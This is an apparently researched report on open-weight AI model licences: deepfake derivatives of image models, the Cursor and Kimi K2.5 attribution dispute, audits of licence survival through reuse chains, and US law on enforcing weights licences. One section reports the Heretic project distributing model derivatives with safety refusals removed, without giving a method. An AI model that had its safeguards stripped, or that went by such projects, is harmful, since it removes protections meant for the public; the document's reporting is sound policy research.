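Kaplan presents local control as one of Llama's advantages for this work. Governments can download the model, fine-tune it on secret data and run it on classified systems without sending anything to an AI company. This also means Meta can't see what they do with it. Kaplan leaves the countries responsible for using the model ethically and in line with international law. Meta has to trust these governments too, but they have an agreement with the company and a reason to keep it.

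### Image models and deepfakes

Stable Diffusion's licence bans harassment, and its flow-down clause extends the ban to derivatives, which should prevent sexual deepfakes of real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted the openly available derivatives for making deepfakes. It classed a derivative as a deepfake model if its purpose was to depict an identifiable person, whether or not the images were sexual.

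They first searched Civitai, a site where people share image models, for all models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". By December 2024 there were 34,439 such models, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times since the site launched in November 2022. About 80 per cent were LoRAs, small files of additional weights that adapt an existing model to a particular style or face. Some creators reported using only about 20 photographs of a person to make one, and a good consumer computer is enough for the training.

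The subjects were not all famous. One had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

Hawkins and colleagues looked more closely at 15,349 derivatives of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer family of open-weight image models, excluding models with very few downloads. They judged by hand from each model's name and description whether it was for deepfakes.

| | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion derivatives examined | 3,872 | 7,119 |
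| Of these, deepfake models | 11 (0.3%) | 799 (11%) |
| Flux derivatives examined | 1,286 | 3,072 |
| Of these, deepfake models | 186 (14.5%) | 1,085 (35%) |

Ninety-six per cent of the deepfake models depicted women. The share of Flux derivatives built to make deepfakes grew after Flux's release in August 2024. In December, 44 per cent of the new Flux LoRAs on Civitai depicted real people.

These figures do not measure licence breaches, since a model that draws an actor in historical costume may never be used to harass anyone. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, so they had to infer sexual purposes from the labels. Uploaders had tagged 14.5 per cent of the celebrity models "sexy" but only 77 models "nude". Sexual use is probably more common than the explicit labels suggest, because Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders good reason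 to be discreet. According to one description, the creator had trained the model on explicit pictures and its images tended to be explicit too. The study also leaves out anything people made at home or shared in private groups.

The websites' rules were often stricter than the licences but were enforced unevenly. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people it represented. Yet it hosted almost 200 of the models, and Hawkins and colleagues found no mention of consent in any of the descriptions they examined. Civitai's rules focused on the pictures visible on the site, so an uploader could offer a model capable of making sexual images as long as the sample pictures were modest.

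Civitai was much stricter about children. Hawkins and colleagues found no model there for photorealistic images of minors, and Civitai reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material. This suggests that it could also have removed many of the adult deepfake models. Uploading was also fairly concentrated. The celebrity models came from 2,804 accounts, one of which had shared 975 models. Closing the busiest accounts would have slowed uploads, though about half of the uploaders had shared only one model.

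Hawkins and colleagues recommend that websites enforce their rules and ask for evidence of consent, that developers add watermarks and filters, and that regulators gain powers over people who make or use such models. None of these recommendations relies on a developer enforcing its licence.

A licence is an arrangement between the owner and the user, and the person harmed by a deepfake is usually neither. Meta's first LLaMA licence expressly gave outsiders no rights under it. If an image model's licence bans harassment, a woman depicted in a deepfake would normally have to persuade the model's developer to enforce the ban for her. Other laws may help her instead, and public authorities can also act, as San Francisco did when it sued sixteen popular deepfake websites (Chiu (2026)).

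### Cursor and the name Kimi K2.5

The most prominent licence dispute of 2026 concerned credit rather than a forbidden use. On 19 March Cursor, an American company that sells an AI-assisted code editor, launched a programming model called Composer 2. Cursor did not mention in its launch material that the model was derived from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had released in January.

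Moonshot's licence adds one condition to the MIT licence, a very permissive open-source licence. A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5" (Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026)). *Cursor’s Kimi K2.5 Disclosure Miss, Explained* estimates Cursor's yearly revenue at more than two billion dollars, or about 167 million a month, which is more than eight times the revenue threshold.

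Composer 2's origin stayed secret for a few hours. According to a timeline on the Chinese technology site BestHub, a user noticed an internal model name that referred to Kimi. Moonshot employees then tested Composer 2's tokenizer, the component that splits text into the pieces a model processes, and found it identical to Kimi's (BestHub's *Is Cursor’s Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?*). This test alone would have proved little, because a company can copy a tokenizer without copying the weights. Together with the name, it was convincing enough that nobody needed the more elaborate fingerprinting methods researchers have developed for identifying a model's origin.

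On 20 March one of the employees publicly asked a Cursor founder about the licence and payment. Cursor confirmed the model's origin the same day. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into the base, and the rest into Cursor's own training (eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*). The licence condition depends on the size of the business, so this split does not affect it, even if Robinson described it fairly.

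The dispute ended amicably. Moonshot employees reportedly deleted their accusations, and the company's official account congratulated Cursor. In the statement, which Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot said Cursor accessed K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI as part of an "authorized commercial partnership". Moonshot did not explain whether this partnership replaced the duty to display the name, so Cursor may have been discourteous without breaking the licence, or Moonshot may have chosen to overlook a breach by a valuable partner.

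Cursor kept using K2.5, including for Composer 2.5 in May. Moonshot got public credit from Cursor, one of the best-known companies in the field. It is unclear whether the dispute influenced the tougher condition that Moonshot later set for Kimi K3.

### Meta's notice to the Heretic project

Developers usually train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for instructions on making weapons. The Heretic Free Software Project distributes derivatives of open-weight models with these refusals removed. In May 2026, a service provider acting for Meta e-mailed the project a legal notice about its Llama derivatives, and the project removed them from every collection of weights it controlled (Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*).

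The known details come from the project's own statement on Reddit, and it is not clear which term Meta relied on. The most obvious candidate is a ban on removing safety measures, but Meta has not applied that ban to every generation of its models. The first LLaMA licence prohibited users from circumventing usage restrictions. The lists of forbidden uses for Llama 2 and Llama 3 contain no such ban, but the policies for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 do. A derivative of Llama 3 might therefore be acceptable on this point even though the same change to Llama 3.2 would not be, but Meta could have objected on other grounds.

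The project complied reluctantly. It announced that it was "recanting" the models, and remarked that Llama trailed 168 models from 23 competitors on a public ranking and that Meta faced lawsuits and investigations over how it had created Llama. It then opened an official mirror on Codeberg, a code-hosting site based in Germany, and began working on ways to keep its models available without depending on any single provider (AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*).

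Meta got the removal it requested, but the notice did not affect copies that other people had already downloaded, and the project could continue with other companies' models. The notice also gave the people running the project a reason to make it harder to take down in the future. The main effect on users who wanted a Llama model without refusals was probably that they had to search longer.

### What a developer can take away

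Anonymity explains only part of the difference between these cases. The ChatBIT researchers published their names and employers, but Meta had no way to pressure them because they had no account it could close and no American customers to lose, and their own government wanted the work. The developer behind Heretic uses an online handle but gave in after receiving an e-mail. The project needed its accounts on model-sharing sites, and a complaint from Meta could have made it lose more than the Llama derivatives.

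Cursor was more exposed because it had paying customers and a reputation among programmers, who are most likely to notice a hidden base model. It also got K2.5 through Fireworks AI, which had its own reasons to stay on good terms with Moonshot. Even so, public embarrassment led Cursor to confirm the origin of its model within about a day, faster than any legal process could have.

In both of these successes, the party that complied lost little. Cursor had to acknowledge a supplier, and Heretic had to delete some files it could do without, but neither had to give up its main activity. Cursor would probably have resisted much harder if Moonshot had demanded that it withdraw Composer 2, and the outcome might then have depended on whether the licence held up in court.

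The developers also acted where their own interests were at stake. Moonshot wanted recognition, and Meta presumably did not want its name attached to models without safeguards. A deepfake, by contrast, mostly harms the person it depicts, and the developer of the image model may lose no customers over it. This weakens the argument that developers are well placed to police misuse because they understand their models best, since they also need a reason to spend money on policing it.

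Moonshot's condition concerned a name displayed on a screen, which anyone could check, and Meta's notice concerned files on public websites, so neither success involved catching someone in a forbidden use. In the ChatBIT case, the use itself was forbidden, and Meta learned of it because the researchers had published it. A military laboratory can avoid such attention by not naming the base model in its papers.

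## Licence audits: how often restrictions survive reuse

Some researchers have examined the licence labels on large numbers of datasets, models and programs. Their counts show how many developers choose use restrictions and how often the licences on derived works still mention them.

### How many models carry use restrictions

In January 2024, McDuff and colleagues found 174,163 model repositories on Hugging Face that stated a licence. Of these, 41,700 (24.0 per cent) had a RAIL, up from about 1 per cent in September 2022. Image generators were the most common type among them, since many people built on Stable Diffusion. Another 3,566 repositories used the Llama 2 licence, which also forbids particular uses. Including them raises the share to 26.0 per cent.

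In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) examined 1.7 million repositories, of which only about 650,000 had a licence. They reported RAILs on 12.1 per cent of models and open-source licences on 61.5 per cent. These percentages must refer to the licensed repositories, because 61.5 per cent of 1.7 million would be more than a million. That makes about 79,000 repositories with a RAIL, nearly twice as many as in January 2024. The share with a RAIL still fell, because the number of other licences grew much faster.

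How far the share fell depends on which licences count. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) put 19.0 per cent of declared model licences in a broader category of licences written specifically for AI, including Llama's. It is unclear how many of these licences McDuff and colleagues included in their 12.1 per cent.

Most repositories have few users, so it is useful to count popular models separately. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* and found use policies for 106 of them (21.2 per cent). That count excludes Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up another 19.2 per cent of the sample. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen but does not mention it in the licences or on the model pages. Including Qwen would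 nearly double the share, though many people who download a Qwen model will never see the policy.

| Date | What the researchers counted | Share with use restrictions or an AI-specific licence |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 174,163 licensed repositories | 24.0%, or 26.0% with Llama 2 |
| April 2025 | 605,367 declared model licences | 19.0% |
| 2025 | About 650,000 licensed repositories | 12.1% |
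| January 2026 | 500 most-downloaded models | 21.2%, without Qwen |

### Developers who changed their terms

Several well-known developers have dropped their use restrictions. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* prohibited a list of uses for its Gemma models, but in April 2026 Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no such list. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) presents the change as clearer for developers, who could now build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service".

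DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, restricted the use of its V2 and V3 models but released R1 and, in April 2026, V4 under the MIT licence. DeepSeek (2026) lists separate terms of service in the V4 documentation for people who use the model through its servers. The company therefore still sets rules for users whose accounts it can close, but no longer for people who download the weights.

In August 2023, Ai2, an American research institute, released Dolma, a large collection of text for training language models, under a licence with use restrictions. Researchers then used Dolma in ways Ai2 had not expected, for example to work out what data closed models might have learned from. According to Ai2's *Making a switch* (2024), these researchers needed a more flexible licence, so in April 2024 Ai2 switched to one that mainly requires attribution. People who already had Dolma could use their copies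 under the new terms without downloading it again. Loosening a licence is easy in this respect, because the owner does not have to find existing copies or persuade anyone to give up a right.

Meta changed course twice in 2026. In April it released Muse Spark as a proprietary model, which Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes as a clean break from the Llama family. In August it released the weights of a less powerful model, Muse Glimmer, under Apache 2.0, according to Thurrott's *Meta Releases Open Source, Open Weight Version*. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that Meta also promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. These models belong to a new family, so their releases do not show that Meta changed the terms for Llama.

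McDuff and colleagues noted in 2025, however, that Stable Diffusion's developers had switched from a RAIL to an open-source licence and later gone back to a RAIL. The researchers also ran an online tool for building custom RAILs. Users created 308 licences with it in fourteen months, most often choosing the research-only version.

Google, DeepSeek and Meta have the resources to write and defend elaborate licences, yet all three have released recent models without a list of forbidden uses. McDuff and colleagues suspect that developers hesitate to include such restrictions because nobody has standardised the clauses or tested them in court. Competition may also matter, since a company choosing between two similar models has a reason to prefer the one with simpler terms.

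### How an audit follows a chain

The adoption figures describe the licence a developer chose. To find out whether restrictions survive reuse, researchers have to trace each dataset to the models trained on it, and each model to the programs that use it. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, July 2026) is the largest study to do this for complete chains.

The researchers began with the datasets that models list on their Hugging Face pages. They then searched GitHub for programs that mention each model by its full name. Because a name might appear only in a comment, they analysed the structure of the code to check that the program used the model. They took the licences of datasets and models from the labels on Hugging Face, and used a tool called ScanCode to identify those of the GitHub programs.

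The labels contained 765 different licence descriptions. Jewitt and colleagues could match 270 of them to known licences, and sorted these licences into categories. Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, allow almost any use if people keep the licence text and copyright notices. AI-specific licences include RAILs and Llama's licence. Other categories cover copyleft, bans on commercial use or adaptation, and share-alike terms, which require people to publish adaptations under the same conditions. The researchers counted empty labels and vague ones, such as "other", as unknown.

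Removing chains with licences that could not be classified left 232,270 chains, running from 3,120 datasets through 5,556 models to 24,076 applications. The chains overlap heavily. One popular model for comparing the meaning of sentences, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, lists 21 training datasets, so a single application that uses it can appear in as many as 21 chains. A few widely used datasets and models therefore have a large effect on the percentages.

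The same model is an example of what the researchers call licence laundering. It is labelled Apache 2.0, but nine of its datasets have no declared licence and three have share-alike terms, which the label doesn't show. Books3, a collection of pirated books that is part of the background to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, similarly circulated under an MIT label.

### Restrictions lost between model and application

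In their 2025 audit, Jewitt and colleagues examined 362,424 links between a model and an application and found a licence conflict in 128,568 of them, or 35.5 per cent. Most of these conflicts, 109,214, involved a model with an AI-specific licence and an application with a permissive one. The rest included combinations such as a model licensed only for non-commercial use in a permissively licensed program.

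The 35.5 per cent figure depends heavily on which rules define a conflict. Jewitt and colleagues assumed that an application must include the original terms of an AI-specific licence, even if its own code has a different licence. For the same links, the rate was 3.2 per cent under rules from the European Commission's licensing assistant and 1.1 per cent under rules from an earlier study. They argue that these older rules miss the restrictions in AI licences, which is a good reason to prefer their own, but the figure remains a judgement about compatibility, not a count of proven violations.

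They also found that choosing a different licence for the application could resolve 86.4 per cent of the conflicts at this step. This points more to carelessness than to deliberate evasion, since many developers could have complied without changing their program.

The 2026 audit measured survival instead of conflict. Jewitt and colleagues looked only at the 87,639 chains with a known licence at every stage, and counted a licence category as surviving if the next item in the chain carried it too.

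| Licence category | Dataset to model | Model to application | Dataset to application |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-specific | 55.8% | 4.2% | Below 7% |
| Copyleft | 0.9% | 39.0% | Below 7% |
| Permissive | Not stated | Not stated | 95.1% |

Share-alike terms and limits on commercial use or adaptation also survived from dataset to application in fewer than 7 per cent of cases. Copyleft terms survived the step to applications much more often than AI-specific licences did. Jewitt and colleagues attribute this to programmers' long experience with copyleft and to existing tools for checking it, but programmers have no comparable tools for checking a ban on surveillance.

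The licence for StarCoder, the BigCode project's model for writing code, prohibits uses such as creating malware. Of 321 applications that used StarCoder and had a known licence, only seven (about 2 per cent) had an AI-specific licence of their own.

In the 2025 audit, 0.4 per cent of applications kept an AI-specific licence, a tenth of the rate in the later audit. The earlier audit included popular models whether or not they listed their training data, while the later one required a complete chain from a dataset. Both rates are very low, but the gap between them is large enough that neither number should be treated as precise.

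### Why the two steps do not multiply

Multiplying 55.8 per cent by 4.2 per cent does not give the share of AI-specific dataset licences that reach an application, because the two rates describe different groups. The first is for datasets with an AI-specific licence, while the second is for all models with such a licence, including models whose developers chose it themselves when no dataset required it.

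Let D, M and A mean that the dataset, the model and the application, respectively, have an AI-specific licence. The survival rate over the whole chain is then

P(A | D) = P(M | D) × P(A | M and D) + P(not M | D) × P(A | not M and D).

The simple multiplication assumes that the dataset's licence doesn't affect how application developers treat models with an AI-specific licence. It also omits the second half of the formula, which covers applications that have an AI-specific licence even though the model in between does not. This can happen by coincidence or because the application also uses another model.

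Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 chains start from datasets with an AI-specific licence, and 558 of the models keep it. If 4.2 per cent of the applications in those 558 chains also keep it, that makes about 23 applications. If 2 per cent of the applications in the other 442 chains have an AI-specific licence for some other reason, that adds about 9. The survival rate would be 3.2 per cent, but this would include the 9 chains in which nobody passed the dataset's terms along.

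Coincidence also explains much of the 95.1 per cent survival rate for permissive licences. In the 2025 audit, 91.1 per cent of the application licences were permissive. If developers ignored the dataset's licence and kept choosing permissive terms for their own code at that rate, about nine in ten permissive licences would still seem to survive. The survival rate is therefore weak evidence that developers were trying to preserve the licences.

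### Missing texts and unclear origins

Permissive licences make a useful comparison because they require so little. If developers ignored only the terms that limit what they can do, they should still keep a copyright notice, which takes almost no effort. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues tested this in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (February 2026), using chains in which the dataset, the model and the application all had permissive labels.

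Only 3.5 per cent of the datasets and 4.2 per cent of the models included the full text of their licence, compared with 91.9 per cent of the applications. Large organisations did no better. Of the 462 datasets and models checked from the 15 most-followed verified organisations on Hugging Face, only seven had both the licence text and a copyright notice.

For models that did have both, applications kept the notice in 121 of 2,104 cases, or 5.75 per cent. This is close to the 4.2 per cent survival rate for AI-specific licences, although the two studies measured different things. Developers seem to neglect licence terms in general, including those that would be easy to follow.

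The design of the websites probably affects how often the full licence text is included. On GitHub, programmers usually put the licence in a separate file that people copy along with the code. On Hugging Face, developers usually select a licence as a label on the model's page. The next developer can see from a label such as "openrail" that restrictions exist, but not what they are. The February audit covered only permissive licences, so repositories with a RAIL may include the full text more often.

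Labels can also be wrong from the start. Jewitt and colleagues describe earlier audits by the Data Provenance Initiative, a research project on AI training data. These audits found that many datasets lacked clear licence documentation and that some had more permissive labels on sharing platforms than their creators had intended. An audit that starts from such a label will count the licence as preserved, even though the creator's restriction was lost before the chain began.

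Missing licences are also very common in the chains from July 2026, 62.3 per cent of which had at least one item with an unknown licence. The top tenth of datasets with an unknown licence accounted for 89.5 per cent of the cases in which a model with a definite licence came from such a dataset. That tenth includes ImageNet, which the audit treats as having no declared licence despite its owners' non-commercial terms. Of the 243 models in the audit that listed ImageNet, 208 had a definite licence. The survival rates cover only chains in which every licence is known, so they leave out ImageNet's restriction.

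### From one model to the next

The chain audits leave out fine-tuning, in which one developer builds on another's model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) compared the licences of original models and their derivatives on Hugging Face. The licence changed in 15.0 per cent of 320,065 cases.

Most licences on Hugging Face are permissive, and keeping a permissive licence preserves no use restriction, so the much better figure here than for applications does not by itself show that restrictions survive more often. When licences did change, they mostly moved from restrictive terms to permissive or copyleft ones. When derivatives of Gemma changed licence, they most often moved to Apache 2.0 or MIT, even though Google's terms at the time required people to pass its agreement on to the next recipient.

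Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action. Inattention may be another reason. About 30 per cent of the derivatives had pages labelled as automatically generated, and derivatives' pages were on average half as long as those of the original models. A developer who lets software write the page may not think about the licence at all.

*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models and 95 who use them in software. The results suggest that few people check where a model came from. Only 27.9 per cent of the publishers and 31.4 per cent of the users had traced a model back beyond its immediate parent. Licence violations were among the three main worries of 14.0 per cent of publishers and 23.2 per cent of users. Yet nearly half of the publishers and about a third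 of the users rated the licence as critical information when choosing a model, so many of them apparently trust the licence as stated.

The survey was small, and fewer than one in ten people invited took part. Those who did may care more about documentation than most developers do, in which case checking is even rarer than their answers suggest.

### Which models the audits miss

Of the 1.92 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025, only 7.1 per cent listed their training data. An audit that starts with datasets cannot include the rest. Jewitt and colleagues say the effect of this omission is unclear, because developers who disclose their data may follow licences better or worse than those who don't. They also concentrated on popular datasets and models, so the results provide little evidence about obscure ones.

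The audits also miss private software, because they found applications by searching public code on GitHub. The furniture shop's chat window from the earlier example would not appear unless the software company had published its code. Companies that keep their code private might comply more often than the audits suggest, since they may have lawyers who check licences, or less often, since nobody outside can inspect the code.

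The researchers compared categories of licence without reading each licence's terms. If an application used StarCoder but carried Llama's licence, the audit would count an AI-specific licence as having survived, even though the two licences have different lists of forbidden uses.

### A lost label is not a forbidden use

Suppose a student writes a program that uses StarCoder to suggest corrections to beginners' code, and publishes it under the MIT licence. The audit counts StarCoder's licence as lost. But that licence doesn't forbid helping beginners, and the MIT label may even be accurate. The repository may contain only the student's code and StarCoder's name, in which case the program downloads the weights from Hugging Face when someone runs it. The MIT licence then applies to the student's code, and StarCoder's terms are still on the model's Hugging Face page.

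The student may have broken the duty to pass on the restrictions, depending on whether publishing such a program counts as distributing the model. Jewitt and colleagues suggest that developers may not realise that building a model into an application creates a derivative work. The claim that it does is more convincing for a program that includes a modified copy of the weights than for one that only names a model. The audits count both kinds of program as applications, so their survival rates don't measure how many developers broke this duty.

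If a criminal used StarCoder to write malware and copied its licence, including the ban on malware, into the project, the audit would count the project among the few that kept the terms. Software that scans code for licences has the same limitation. It may detect that a program uses a restricted model, but it usually cannot detect what people do with the program. The survival rates therefore set neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often people use models for forbidden purposes, and nobody has a reliable figure for that.

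A missing licence restriction matters most when the user would have obeyed it. A police supplier may find a useful program under the MIT licence and pass it through legal review without learning that the model inside it must not be used for surveillance. Contractor and colleagues hoped that legal review would make large organisations comply, but this depends on the restriction still being attached when the lawyers review the software.

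## Legal analysis: can a licence bind whoever holds the weights

A licence may bind someone who has never seen it if the owner has a legal right that doesn't depend on agreement, such as copyright. A contract generally binds only the people who made it. Whether a licence can bind whoever holds a model's weights therefore depends largely on whether anyone owns a copyright in them.

Suppose company A publishes the weights of a language model and requires people to click a button accepting a licence before they download them. The licence forbids using the model for medical advice and requires anyone who passes the weights on to include the same ban. B, a hobbyist, clicks the button, downloads the weights and reposts them without any licence. Company C downloads them from B without agreeing to anything and opens a paid website that interprets blood tests. The website is otherwise legal, so only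 A's licence could prohibit it.

The fullest analysis of such cases under American law is *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024), by a computer scientist and a law professor. They argue that developers and policymakers treat terms that restrict use as an effective safeguard even though the rights behind them are doubtful. At the time, they knew of no developer that had asked a court for damages or an injunction over a forbidden use. Developers had only suspended some accounts on their hosted services.

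### Whether anyone owns the weights

Copyright would solve A's problem with C if it protects the weights, because C copied them by downloading them, and copying a protected work requires permission. To rely on the permission in A's licence, C would have to accept its terms. Without a licence, the download would infringe A's copyright, even if C didn't know that A objected. But if the weights are not protected, C needs no permission and can ignore the licence. Open-source licences depend on the same mechanism, which is why Chae and colleagues call them copyright licences at their core.

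American copyright requires a human author. In guidance from March 2023, the US Copyright Office compared a prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist. It reasoned that the person describes what they want but the machine determines how the work is made, so the person is not the author. A federal appeals court confirmed the human author requirement in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a case about a picture whose owner credited it entirely to a machine.

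Henderson and Lemley apply the same reasoning to weights. A's engineers chose the training data and the method, but a program set the billions of numbers that make up the weights. Developers can steer the result, for example by training a model on texts that favour one political view, but they control the individual numbers no more than someone who writes a prompt controls the details of the picture it generates.

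The Copyright Act also excludes from protection any "procedure, process, system, [or] method of operation", in whatever form it is recorded. Weights arguably fall under this exclusion because they specify how to calculate an output from an input.

A's best answer is to compare the weights to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Courts protect object code although few people can read it, and C copied A's file whole, just as a software pirate copies a program. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code translates text that a programmer wrote, while weights do not translate anything a person wrote. This reply is good on authorship but weaker on function, because courts protect object code even though it is also functional. A judge who accepted A's engineers as authors might therefore not rule against A just because weights are functional.

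A has a stronger claim to the software it supplies for running the model, since people wrote it. But C doesn't need that software, because many other programs can run the same weights. A could also argue that the weights contain memorised copies of texts A owns, but few developers would want to make that argument while copyright owners are suing them on the same theory.

No court has settled whether a licence can bind whoever holds the weights. Chae and colleagues think weights are less likely than source code to qualify for copyright, but they rely on Henderson and Lemley for this, so the two sources are not independent. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) found no agreement on whether standard open-source licences can govern weights.

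### Conditions and covenants

Even if A owns a copyright, a breach of its licence is not necessarily an infringement. American courts distinguish between conditions, which limit the permission itself, and covenants, which are promises made alongside it. Someone who breaks a condition is using the work without permission and infringes copyright, while breaking a covenant is only a breach of contract. The difference matters because a copyright owner who registered the work in time can claim damages set by statute for infringement, without proving a loss.

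*Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) concerned free software that volunteers had written for controlling model trains. A company copied some of the files into a commercial product without the credits and notices that the licence required. The licence allowed copying "provided that" users met such terms. The appeals court ruled that these terms were conditions, so an open-source developer could sue for copyright infringement even though the software was free.

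*MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) concerned a bot that played the online game World of Warcraft while the player was away, which Blizzard's terms prohibited. A computer copies the game into its memory to run it, and Blizzard argued that players who used a bot had no permission to make this copy. The court disagreed, holding that a breach of the licence terms infringes copyright only if it is connected to one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying, adapting or distributing the work. Otherwise, a software company could turn any conduct it disliked into copyright infringement, since all software is copied into memory when it runs.

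B's breach resembles the one in *Jacobsen* because B distributed the weights without the required terms, and distribution is one of a copyright owner's exclusive rights. C's website is more like the bot, because using the model to interpret a blood test involves no more copying than using it to write a poem. A therefore has a better copyright claim over B's omission of the licence terms than over C's medical advice, which the licence was meant to prevent.

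Careful drafting can improve A's position. BigCode made its permission conditional on obeying the use restrictions, while BigScience granted permission irrevocably, so BigCode has a better argument that its bans are conditions. After *MDY*, though, that wording may not be enough in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California.

The outcome also depends on whom the licence covers. If A's licence extends to everyone who receives a copy, as open-source licences usually do, C may count as a licensee who has merely broken a covenant. If it covers only people who get the weights directly from A, C has no permission and A can sue over the download. AlphaFold 3's terms are closer to the second kind. A developer who wants the model to spread has to give up some of that control.

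### What B accepted and C did not

A has a fairly simple case that B made a contract. American courts generally enforce online terms if the website gave reasonable notice of them, and a button marked "accept" easily meets that standard. Henderson and Lemley observed that Meta and Stability AI both used such buttons on their official download pages, while another website let people use Stable Diffusion without showing any terms.

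C is in a different position. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), an appeals court held that people who clicked a download button were not bound by a licence they could see only by scrolling down the page. C had even less notice, because B's page had no licence.

Courts have sometimes enforced terms attached to an object or a copy of software against later owners. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this would help A, because the terms have to be attached to some kind of property. B removed the terms, and A may have no property rights in the weights. A could have a claim if C had arranged for B to remove the licence, but here C only found a file on the internet.

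A would also have trouble proving a loss, even in a case against B. Contract damages normally compensate for losses caused by the breach, and A gave the weights away. If the licence had required a fee for commercial use, A could claim the unpaid fee. The loss from a missing ban on medical advice is much harder to value in money. A could also ask the court to order B to restore the licence or remove the file, but neither order would affect C's copy.

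*SFC v. Vizio*, a lawsuit over open-source software in televisions, raises related questions about who can enforce a licence and what they can ask for. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit, bought a Vizio television in 2018 and found software on it under the GNU General Public License, a copyleft licence that requires companies distributing the software to provide its source code. The Conservancy thought Vizio's responses to its requests were inadequate and sued in California in 2021. It wants the code and "no financial compensation", according to its case page. That avoids putting a monetary value on the breach, but the law firm Baker Botts, in its commentary *When Consumers Enforce Open Source*, still expects actual harm to be difficult to prove.

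In earlier American cases, only copyright holders had sued over these licences, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), but the Conservancy sued as a customer. It argued that the licence was meant to benefit buyers like itself, so it could enforce the contract as a third-party beneficiary. It also argued that Vizio had promised it the source code directly, since a menu on the television offered the code on request.

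In December 2025, the judge tentatively sided with the Conservancy on the direct promise, according to Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* (2025). But in February 2026 she left both arguments to a jury because the parties disputed the licence's intent, as well as who had asked for the code and when. PPC Land's *Vizio open source trial that could shake the smart TV ad industry* reported that the court had scheduled the trial for 10 August 2026. No verdict appears to have been reported since.

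A win for the Conservancy would help some people enforce licences they did not write. If B had made C accept the medical ban, for example, A might claim to be a beneficiary of their agreement. A patient who received bad advice might try the same argument, but the licence's author can rule it out, as Meta did when it gave outsiders no rights under the first LLaMA licence. A ban on medical advice would also need continued supervision, whereas a court can simply order a company to hand over code, which is what Vizio allegedly owes.

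### When federal copyright law overrides the contract

A's contract claim against B could still fail because of preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Contracts are a matter of state law, and the Copyright Act displaces state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. It can do so even when copyright doesn't protect the material. One appeals court described the shadow of the Act's preemption as "notably broader than the wing of its protection". A's contract could therefore be preempted for creating a right similar to copyright, even if its weights don't qualify for copyright. Henderson and Lemley note that no court has directly decided whether preemption covers works made by machines, though they expect that it does.

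Courts usually ask whether a claim contains an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. They disagree about whether a contract provides one.

The leading case in favour of contracts is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a Seventh Circuit decision. ProCD sold telephone listings on disc under a licence that excluded commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and sold access to the listings online. The listings were not protected by copyright, but the court enforced the licence, reasoning that a contract affects only its parties while copyright applies to everyone. The case is a very strong precedent for a developer enforcing a non-commercial restriction on weights, but only against someone who agreed to the licence.

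The Second Circuit, which includes New York, took the opposite approach in *Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, a song lyrics website, did not own the lyrics but prohibited visitors from copying its transcriptions. It accused Google of displaying them in search results. The court held that federal law overrode the claim because Genius was trying to control copying through a contract. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

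The position in California is uncertain. Henderson and Lemley cite a 2017 survey that counted the Ninth Circuit among the courts that follow *ProCD*, but they think the court may have moved towards the Second Circuit's view. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), William Alsup, a federal trial judge in California, added another objection, conflict preemption. Bright Data had collected and sold public posts from the social network X, whose terms prohibited this. Alsup rejected X's claims because they would have created a "private copyright system" over posts that X did not own and stopped people from relying on fair use, the American rule that permits some unauthorised copying. He did not rule out enforcing privacy laws or contracts negotiated between sophisticated parties.

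The result may therefore depend on where A sues and which term it tries to enforce. Henderson and Lemley's analysis suggests roughly the following.

| Restriction | Courts that follow *ProCD* | Second Circuit | Judge Alsup's approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training of rival models | May survive | Probably overridden | Overridden |
| No commercial use | Almost certainly survives | Overridden if it amounts to a ban on copying | Doubtful |
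| No harmful uses | Probably survives | May survive | Uncertain, but public policy favours it |

Bans on harmful uses do relatively well because they concern what someone does with a model. A ban on impersonation, for example, protects privacy and identity. The Ninth Circuit made a similar distinction in a case where the clothing company Abercrombie & Fitch had used a photograph of surfers in an advertising campaign. It held that the surfers could sue over the use of their names and likenesses, even though copyright covered the photograph.

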